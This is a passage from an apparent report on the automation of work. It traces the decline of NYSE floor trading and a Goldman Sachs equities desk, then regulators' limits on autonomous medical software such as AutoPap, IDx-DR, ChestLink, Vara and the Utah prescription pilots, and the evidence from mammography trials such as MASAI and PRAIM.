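| 2007 | 44% | 11% (first half) | 5% |
| 2009 | 27% | 22% | 6% |

The floor's share of NYSE volume recovered in 2009, but this was only partly a return to manual trading. By then the exchange had renamed its specialists "designated market makers" and given them algorithms, so some of the "floor" trading was automated too.

Beunza and Millo conclude that the NYSE automated because the law forced it to, not because fast software had become available. The table supports this only in part. About half of the floor's decline between 2000 and 2007 had happened by 2005, before the exchange had to comply with the SEC's rule. Foreign exchanges also gave up their floors without that rule, London in 1986 and Paris by 1989. The rule explains the speed of the final collapse better than its cause.

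Until then, few specialists had lost their jobs to automation. In 1975, 381 specialists worked for 67 firms. Stoll (2006), in *Electronic Trading in Stock Markets*, found about as many three decades later, but in only seven firms. He attributed the mergers to economies of scale, while Pollock, in *What Financial Trading Systems Tell Us About Markets*, suggests that the firms may also have wanted to protect their profits from competition. Growth in trading helps explain why the jobs lasted. Trading of 10 million shares a day had caused the paperwork crisis of the 1960s, but for 1986 the NYSE planned on a daily average of 125 million.

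Then the jobs disappeared quickly. In April 2007 UBS, a Swiss bank, cut 23 of its 30 staff on the NYSE floor, including nine of 16 floor brokers, according to WatersTechnology's *UBS Cuts NYSE Floor Staff* (2007). The number of people working on the floor fell from 3,000 to about 1,500 in a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). Although someone who joined in 1976, the year DOT started, could have had a 30-year career there, someone who joined in 2000 had a good chance of losing the job within ten years and could not have predicted this from the previous 25 years of stable employment.

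Trading fits the claim that replacement usually arrives in narrow niches, since the first unsupervised machines handled only odd lots. It is also the clearest case so far in which a narrow start did not protect the occupation in the end.

### The 600 traders at Goldman Sachs

One desk at the New York headquarters of Goldman Sachs, an American investment bank, shrank from 600 traders at its peak in 2000 to two by January 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's (2017) report of a talk at Harvard by Marty Chavez, the bank's deputy chief financial officer. The desk bought and sold American shares on the orders of large clients. Many accounts of automation on Wall Street give these figures as if they covered all of the bank's traders.

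Other versions differ slightly. Business Insider, citing a Credit Suisse report based on a conversation with Chavez, reported that the number fell from 600 to fewer than ten. In 2018 the bank's president, David Solomon, said it had employed 500 people to make markets in stocks 15 to 20 years earlier and now employed three, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Trading Desk That Once Had 500 People Is Down to Three* (2018). In all three versions, the job had almost vanished from that desk. But all three come from executives who were explaining how much technology the bank used, and Chavez's starts from the desk's busiest year.

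About 200 computer engineers supported the trading programs, so the two remaining traders were not doing the work of 600 people by themselves. If the engineers worked only for this desk, its total staff fell by about two-thirds, from 600 to 202. Chavez gave a similar ratio for currency trading, where he said one engineer could replace four traders. Automation still replaced traders on a large scale, but the new jobs went to people with different skills.

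Goldman's desk was not typical of the whole industry. MIT Technology Review cites an estimate by Coalition, a research firm, that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of revenue from trading ordinary shares. By that estimate, more than half still came from other trades 17 years after Goldman's peak.

### Trades that still involve people

Corporate bonds were among the first securities that the NYSE tried to automate, but dealers still traded many of them by telephone long after shares had gone electronic. A large company usually has one main class of share but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Many of these bonds do not trade on a given day. Splitting a large order into smaller ones does not help if nobody is buying. A dealer can buy the whole amount and hold it until a customer appears, but this requires money and a guess about who might want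 it.

A bond investor can telephone one dealer or use an electronic system to ask many dealers for a price at once. The electronic system suits small trades in bonds that are easy to sell. A large trade is risky to advertise because dealers who see the request but don't win the business still learn that someone wants to sell. By 2017, banks were already automating more of their trading in currencies and corporate debt, according to MIT Technology Review, with algorithms designed to imitate a human trader as closely as possible.

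The market for US government bonds is divided in the same way. In *The Transition to Electronic Communications Networks in the Secondary Treasury Market*, Mizrach and Neely (2006) found that electronic systems had their clearest advantages for bonds that were alike and traded often. Human brokers remained useful when buyers and sellers had to negotiate amounts or settlement details.

Some open outcry has survived in options, which give the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. In 2022 traders on the floor of the Chicago exchange Cboe still handled about 30% of options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CME's Last Open Outcry Pit Makes Leap to Post-Libor World*. Cboe's *The Legacy of Open Outcry Trading* shows that the floor was still open in 2026. Not everyone thinks these trades need people. Thomas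 Fitch, whose company makes trading algorithms, told BNN Bloomberg that open outcry was holding back CME's market in interest-rate options.

The NYSE also still has a floor, the only one among American stock exchanges. Its designated market makers mostly supervise software. When Beunza and Millo watched one in 2009, he was looking at six screens, and no broker came to talk to him in an hour. His algorithm bought when a price moved more than three dollars from its average, a pattern he said he used to recognise by gut feeling. People took over from the software at the start and end of the day, when the exchange held auctions to set opening and closing prices, and when a price moved so sharply that the software stopped. In effect, this left the market makers with a profitable niche. Under the Hybrid system, the opening and closing auctions had brought in as much as 70% of specialists' income.

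## Medical tests that regulators let machines report alone

For years the exchanges' owners decided which trades a machine could handle, but in medicine a regulator decides. Its clearance usually specifies which patients, images and results a machine may deal with alone. Clearance documents are good evidence about niches because regulators write these limits down before anyone uses the machine.

### AutoPap and the unread quarter

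In a cervical smear test, a nurse or doctor takes cells from the neck of the womb, and a laboratory looks for abnormal ones that could turn into cancer. For decades, technicians examined every slide through a microscope and could easily miss a few abnormal cells among thousands. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) reports Australian data showing that technicians were 25 times as likely to mistake an abnormal slide for a normal one if it had 50 or fewer abnormal cells.

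AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, scanned slides with video microscopes and ranked them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. In September 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it to recheck slides that technicians had already passed, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record.

NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to examine slides first, so that laboratories could file some without a technician looking at them. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. Citeline's *In Brief* reported that NeoPath returned the following August with data from about 31,500 slides. In January 1998 the panel backed the application 8–0, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for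 Primary Screening*. The FDA approved it on 5 May.

Under the terms in BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review, and had to select at least 15% for a second human reading. It could process only conventional smears that the laboratory had not designated as high-risk. A slide could be high-risk because the woman had, for example, an earlier abnormal result, an HIV infection or bleeding after menopause.

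These terms reduced the technicians' work by at most 18%. Federal rules already required laboratories to read about 10% of slides twice, which makes about 110 readings per 100 slides. With AutoPap, technicians would read at least 75 of every 100 slides once and 15 of them again, for a total of at least 90 readings.

The supporting study was prospective and covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. The same publication's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reported that laboratories caught 33% more abnormalities with AutoPap than without it, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed, and also did better on false positives. But the study compared two whole procedures, and technicians using AutoPap still read three-quarters of the slides,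 knowing which ones AutoPap had rated most suspicious. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from their reading, and it is not direct evidence about the slides nobody read.

A later English trial of more than 73,000 samples compared manual reading with reading assisted by a rival system or by AutoPap, which had a new owner and was now called FocalPoint. Both systems also guided people to suspicious parts of a slide. Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading to serious precancerous changes, according to LabMedica's *Manual Cytology Preferred to Automatic Method*. Yet if labs had left FocalPoint's "no further review" slides unread, they would have missed less than 1% of those changes in routine samples. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from slides that people read with a machine's guidance. The researchers recommended against automation-assisted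 reading, although it had raised productivity by 60% to 80%.

American laboratories had meanwhile settled just below the legal limit. In 2006 the medical director of Kaiser's regional laboratories in northern California told Titus that no person read about 20% of their slides, and called this "a godsend" because technicians were scarce. The share was also about 20% at Massachusetts General Hospital, where David Wilbur, who ran cytology and had led the AutoPap study, pointed out that a slide nobody looks at cannot produce a false alarm. At a third laboratory the machine would have cleared 23% or 24% of slides, but excluding high-risk slides reduced this to about 18%.

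Many European laboratories let the same machine clear up to 50%. The rules may therefore have limited the American niche more than the technology did, although the European laboratories could also have had lower-risk patients.

Some American pathologists objected to the FDA's exclusion of high-risk women. They argued that if AutoPap found more disease than technicians did, the exclusion denied the better test to those who needed it most. A few laboratories ran high-risk slides through the machine anyway and then had a technician read them all. This gave those women the benefit of the machine's ranking, but it went beyond the original approval.

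### A virus test removes most of the reading

High-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV) cause nearly all cervical cancer. Laboratory equipment can detect the virus in a sample without anyone looking at the cells. Cancer usually takes at least ten years to develop after infection, according to the English screening guidance, *Cervical screening* (2025), so a woman without the virus can safely wait years for her next test. Several national programmes now test for the virus first and examine the cells only if they find it.

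The Dutch public health institute's *Monitor 2022 BVO Baarmoederhalskanker* (RIVM, 2023) covers 331,657 participants in the national cervical screening programme. Laboratories examined cells from about 34,400 of them, or 10%. The programme advised about 8% of participants to have a follow-up smear six or twelve months later. Even if all of them had done so, technicians would have read fewer than one smear for every five participants.

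In 2024, 12.4% of 385,768 participants tested positive, according to RIVM's *Monitor Dutch cervical cancer screening programme 2024* (2025). The share has risen partly because more people use self-sampling kits, which give more positive results. Negative results have been reliable. Among people invited in 2018 who tested negative, 61 (about 0.01%) developed cervical cancer before their next invitation.

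England adopted HPV testing nationwide by December 2019. NHS Digital's *Appendix J* cites pilot sites and foreign studies suggesting that the need to examine cells would fall by 80% to 85%. The Royal College of Pathologists later cited an estimate of about 70%. By March 2020, eight of the 48 laboratories that had screened smears remained. They authorised results for 3.35 million samples in 2023–24, according to NHS Digital's *Section 2*.

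From 2016–17, laboratories struggled to recruit and keep staff to read smears because the work was expected to disappear, and women waited longer for their results. Radiology could have had a similar shortage if more people had followed Hinton's advice. The forecast about smears was correct, unlike Hinton's, but laboratories still needed people to read them until the switch.

AutoPap did not gradually expand from a quarter of the slides to all of them. In *Technological advances*, Castanon (2020) reports that Wales introduced FocalPoint in October 2012 and switched to HPV testing in September 2018, and says the "no further review" technology might become obsolete. *Cervical screening* does not approve FocalPoint for use in England, because nobody has evaluated it in a programme that tests for HPV first.

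Cervical screening, like machine translation, made its largest advance through a new method rather than the expansion of an old niche. In screening, even the input changed, from the appearance of cells to the presence of a virus. The share of slides that AutoPap reported without a technician stayed near 20%, and anyone who relied on that figure to forecast the future of smear reading would have wrongly concluded that technicians' jobs were safe.

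In 2006 William Tench, a pathologist whose Californian laboratory used the machine, told Titus that he did not expect American pathologists to be screening smears the same way in five to ten years. He said that if he were starting out, he would learn molecular testing instead. Britain changed its screening method two or three years after the end of that range. Tench had based his forecast on what the smear was for and whether another test could serve the same purpose.

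English laboratories may release negative HPV test results without a person checking each one, provided they have validated the process. This lets machines report the great majority of samples alone, a much larger share than the FDA ever allowed AutoPap to report. The rules still make a consultant pathologist responsible for every result the laboratory issues.

### IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease

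In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy without needing a doctor to interpret them. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, although AutoPap had already been clearing slides without human review for 20 years. Unlike AutoPap, IDx-DR may also report that a patient has the disease. Staff in a family doctor's office take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

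*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten American clinics. The researchers compared the software's results with a specialist reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly passed 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% beforehand.

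These figures also mean that 25 of the 581 people it passed, about 4%, had the disease. That would be a terrible error rate for software clearing mammograms. It is more tolerable here because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, the next test is only a year away, and many Americans with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. Without the software, those people may not be tested at all, much as Euratom's scientists would often have had no translation without a machine.

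The software may report alone only on adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA also excluded pregnant women and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The photographs must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, according to Works in Progress. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. In the trial, it gave a result for about 96% of patients.

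The FDA lets makers of assistive software show that it performs as well as products already on the market. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject images that are blurry, come from an unusual scanner or are beyond what it can reliably read. With assistive software, a doctor reads every image and can notice such problems.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software, accepts some of the liability for wrong results by reimbursing clinics for the resulting damages if they used the software exactly as the FDA label requires. This reassures clinics whose own insurers may exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. A clinic that tests a patient outside the label loses the protection, so the company's liability has the same limits as the software's approved medical use.

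### Normal chest X-rays

IDx-DR gives a result for nearly every case it receives, but European regulators have allowed software to report only the images it classifies as clearly normal. In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to issue final reports on chest X-rays in which it detects no abnormalities. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

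*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested AI software on existing X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, those 120 were less than 8% of the total. The same software could clear a much larger share in a family practice, where most chest X-rays are normal. The size of a niche defined by the test result can therefore vary widely between settings.

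Ten of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink called normal had an abnormality, though only one of the ten had a critical finding. ChestLink flagged 99% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had mentioned abnormalities on just 72% of them. However, a hospital radiologist may leave out a minor finding that the patient's doctor already knows about.

### Clearly normal mammograms

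Vara's September 2026 certification applies the same principle to breast screening. The software may report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist reading it, but at least one radiologist must read all other mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so each one the software clears could save two readings.

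The certification also covers a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets an operating point for each site, in effect how normal a mammogram must look before the software may clear it. It also tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for further tests. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

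Vara argues that monitoring the software in use matters more than a good study result, because software that worked well in one setting can perform worse when a clinic buys new equipment or starts inviting women of other ages. The largest study Vara relies on, PRAIM, tested radiologists reading with the software's help, not the software reporting alone, so monitoring has to make up for some missing evidence.

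The detection rate may not reveal a small decline in the software's accuracy. The invented clinic from the threshold calculation screens 100,000 women a year, and the software clears half the scans. At about six cancers per 1,000 women, the clinic would find about 600 a year, and chance alone could easily move that total by 50 in either direction. If the software went from one extra miss per 10,000 cleared scans to three, the total would fall by only ten, which is too few to notice. The missed cancers would come to light later, when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

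The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of such software, but not until 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to The Next Web. The certification does not oblige any programme to use the software. Vara states that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and that national guidelines may not yet permit it. It expects the certification to enable further research first, with a careful introduction over the coming decade.

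### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone beyond medical tests and let AI renew prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that companies can try out new services. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews doctors' prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding painkillers with a risk of abuse and treatments for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class alone.

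A second pilot, which began on 5 October, lets AI start a treatment. Software from Nolla Health can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The software is assistive for the first 100 patients, because a physician approves every prescription. It then becomes autonomous, and the physician reviews each decision after it has taken effect until the 500th patient, then only a weekly sample.

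That is much less evidence than the FDA wanted for AutoPap. If a physician found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the state could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. These numbers would not justify letting a machine report mammograms alone, but an unsuitable acne cream usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops using it. A regulator can reasonably accept a short trial and learn the rest from use when errors do little harm and can be reversed.

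### The boundaries compared

| System | Population | Input | Permitted output | Fallback | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, US, 1998 | Women not marked as high-risk | Conventional smear slide | No further review, for up to 25% of slides | A technician reads the slide | Approval does not assign liability; a laboratory supervisor oversees use |
| HPV test, England | People in the cervical screening programme | Cervical sample | Negative result | A specialist examines the cells | A consultant pathologist is responsible for all results |
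| IDx-DR, US, 2018 | Adults with diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy | Clear photographs of the retina | Referral, or another test in 12 months | An eye specialist examines the patient | The maker, if the clinic follows the label |
| ChestLink, Europe, 2022 | Patients having a chest X-ray | Chest X-ray | Normal report | A radiologist reads the image | Depends on national law and contracts |
| Vara, Europe, 2026 | Women in organised breast screening | Screening mammogram | Normal report | A radiologist reads the image, or the whole site returns to human reading | Depends on national law and contracts |
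| Doctronic, Utah, 2026 | Patients already taking a listed medicine | Prescription history and the patient's answers | Renewal | A doctor decides | The company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI |
| Nolla Health, Utah, 2026 | Patients with acne | Information the patient supplies | New prescription from a short list | A doctor decides | Depends on state law and contracts |

Four of the seven systems can only report that nothing is wrong. Their main risk is missing disease, so regulators focused on keeping difficult cases away from them. The Utah pilots allow a more active decision but limit which medicines it can cover. In every case, a person handles the patients excluded from the system, so someone has to stay good enough at the task to handle its harder cases.

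The limits regulators set are a poor guide to how much work machines actually do, because a laboratory with an approved machine still needs enough cases to make it worth running. Tench's laboratory owned its AutoPap, but its yearly volume had fallen from at least 35,000 smears to 6,000 or 7,000, largely because of changes in its contracts with local health insurers. By 2006 the maintenance contract alone was becoming hard to afford. He told Titus that if volume fell further, the laboratory might stop doing smears, because he was not willing to go back to reading them without the machine. For newer devices, insurance claims are a better measure of how much they are used than the number of clearances.

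## Trials and routine use of software that reads medical images

Researchers cannot tell from insurance claims whether a device helps patients. Most American breast-screening clinics were using software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms years before there was good evidence that it did not help clinics find more cancers.

### Computer-aided detection

This assistive software is called computer-aided detection. The FDA (1998) announced on 29 June that it had approved the first such system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. In the studies behind the approval, radiologists detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers with it and about 80 without it, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*.

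Early results from clinics also looked good. Freer and Ulissey found that the software's marks increased cancer detections by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In many early studies, radiologists recorded an opinion before seeing the marks and another afterwards. This design measures what radiologists gain from the marks, but not what they lose if they search less carefully because they know the marks are coming.

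In 2001, clinics used the software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for using the software in 2002. By 2008, clinics used it on 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). The share was 81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals. We would expect such a rapid rise if payment had been the main obstacle.

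Researchers then linked 429,345 mammograms, taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002, to cancer registries. After seven of the clinics adopted the software during that period, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms and their biopsy rate from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000. Their cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at these clinics after the change.

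A later, much larger comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with the software and without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among 107 radiologists who used it for only some of their mammograms, sensitivity was lower when they used it. By then the software was costing more than $400 million a year.

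Neither comparison was randomised, and an English trial that did randomise women had a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with the software. Two readers detected 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with the software detected 198, but the recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with the software. This is hard to reconcile with the American records. Two readers find more cancers than one, so a reader who matches two by using the software should also find more than one reader without it. One possible explanation is that readers consider the software's marks more carefully than usual in a trial, because they know researchers are comparing them with their colleagues.

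### Relying on missing marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested how readers respond when the software misses a cancer (*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, 2004). They used mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that ImageChecker had missed. It had marked the wrong place in 11 of these cases and nothing in the other nine. The 20 British readers who saw the marks recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 68% for the 19 who saw the mammograms without marks.

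| Cancers | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest for the mammograms with no marks. ImageChecker placed an average of about two marks on each case, so readers may have taken an unmarked mammogram as a sign that nothing was wrong. Some may have searched it less thoroughly, and others may have dismissed something doubtful.

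The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random, because they added the group without marks only after the first group had done surprisingly badly. The readers with marks also did somewhat worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. All of them had used ImageChecker in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. In that earlier trial of 50 readers, the marks made no significant difference to overall sensitivity or specificity.

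Still, over-reliance on the software could explain why American clinics did not find more cancers with it, even though it marks most of them. Radiologists may have missed some cancers because the software had not marked them, offsetting the extra ones they found because of its marks.

### The MASAI trial

Newer programs use deep learning, and the strongest evidence about them comes from MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a Dutch program called Transpara. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

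*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the radiologists used the program. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, could turn on marks over suspicious areas after looking at the images themselves.

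The researchers chose interval cancers as their main outcome, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported that result. The table combines it with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

| | With Transpara | Standard screening |
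|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with Transpara. This design could cut readings by about half at most, because a person still read every mammogram. Radiologists also detected 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

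The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extremely suspicious, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. Automatically recalling every flagged woman would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled in total.

The benefit may also be smaller than 29%. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the increase in detection after the first 80,033 women was about 20% and narrowly missed statistical significance. Subtracting those results from the final ones gives about 94 cancers detected with Transpara and 58 without it among the remaining 26,000 women, an increase of about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software better. But the detection rate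 in the standard group fell in this last part of the trial, so the larger increase looks more like chance.

### Non-inferiority and the extra cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether screening with the software was not much worse than standard screening. To show this, the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard screening.

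The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the software, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, the trial narrowly established non-inferiority. The interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists detected with Transpara, and little from the drop of about 11 in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues' rates imply about 82 interval cancers with Transpara and 93 without. With these counted as misses, sensitivity was 338/420 with Transpara and 262/355 without.

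Random assignment should put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the Transpara group. Some of this difference could be chance. The rest must be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms only does harm.

The evidence on which kind they were is mixed. Radiologists found three low-grade in situ cancers in each group. Such cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and often never do. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Results from the women's next screening would help settle the question, since finding cancers earlier should leave fewer to find then.

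The MASAI researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that low scores would discourage false alarms and high scores would make them look harder. Low scores could also have led them to overlook cancers, as unmarked mammograms may have done in the 2004 experiment. The interval cancer result suggests that any such losses were no larger than the gains.

The trial is good evidence that software can take over most of the second reader's work. It is much weaker evidence for letting software clear mammograms alone, because a human read even the lowest-scoring ones. The trial also took place in one region, with one brand of X-ray equipment and mostly experienced radiologists.

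The saving also depends on already having a second reader. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for DeepHealth, a seller of such software, note in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* that one radiologist normally reads each mammogram in the United States. An American clinic could not cut its readings by 44%, as the Swedish clinics did, without leaving many mammograms with no human reader.

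### PRAIM and other studies of breast screening

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use Vara's software for each mammogram. Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

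The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, and those changes led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alerts.

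After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls fell from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some radiologists looked at the software's tags first, read the normal mammograms in Vara's viewer, and then switched to their usual viewer for the difficult ones. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to give most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag. Without this weighting, detection was only about 8% higher with the software, and recalls were 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a test with a sham intervention that correctly showed no effect, but this kind of adjustment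 is still less reliable than randomisation.

In both PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists detected more cancers with the software, but the types of extra cancers differed. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. In PRAIM, more than half of the increase was in situ, and the 8% rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM, whose published results do not include interval cancers.

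Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. This calculation is the closest PRAIM comes to testing the arrangement for which Vara later won its certification, but no site worked this way during the study.

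In the group that used the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The threshold calculation for the invented clinic used an assumption of one extra miss per 10,000 cleared mammograms, which may have been optimistic. The lower rate in the software group could mean that radiologists looked less carefully when they saw the "normal" tag, but it could just as easily mean that they moved odd-looking mammograms to their usual viewer.

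*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes two other prospective studies. Software replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, and helped a single radiologist in AI-STREAM, a Korean one.

| Study | Usual reading | Reading with software | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two radiologists | One radiologist, or two for a score of 10 | +29% | +8%, not significant |
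| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, at least one with software | +18%, adjusted | −2.5%, not significant |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Two radiologists | One radiologist and software | +4% | −4% |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist | One radiologist with software | +14% | No significant change |

The review pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM to get an average increase of 13%, but recommends against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

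ScreenTrustCAD also estimated that software as the only first reader would have found about 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. This supports the case for letting software clear mammograms alone, but radiologists still read every mammogram during the study, and they decided together whether to recall the women whose mammograms the software flagged.

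### Drafted reports and general-purpose models

Generative models can draft a whole radiology report, which a radiologist then corrects and signs. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) tested an X-ray model built by the researchers' own hospital group, Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. Across 23,960 X-rays, radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per report with a draft and 189 seconds without, a saving of 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy.

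The study was not randomised, and the model's developers ran it. Even if the saving is real, a radiologist who spends 36% of the day interpreting images, as those in Vancouver did, would save less than 6% of the day. A draft that leaves out a tumour could also mislead a radiologist, as a missing mark could, and a review of 800 reports is too small to measure such rare mistakes.

The general-purpose models behind chatbots can attempt almost any image. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested several of them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 51% on the same cases, higher than the trainees. Both models are now more than a year old, and current ones are probably better.

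A high score on such a test would leave much unknown about how a model would perform in routine work. The researchers picked hard cases, each with a diagnosis to find, but most screening images are normal, and a reader must avoid raising false alarms about them. No general-purpose model has yet been tested in a trial like MASAI.

### What billing records show

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to the start of June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. Only two kinds of procedure had more than 10,000 claims. Software that assesses coronary artery disease from CT scans had about 67,000, and software that tests for diabetic retinopathy had about 15,000. The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 AI devices. For comparison, clinics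 billed Medicare for computer-aided detection on 4.3 million screening mammograms in 2008 alone.

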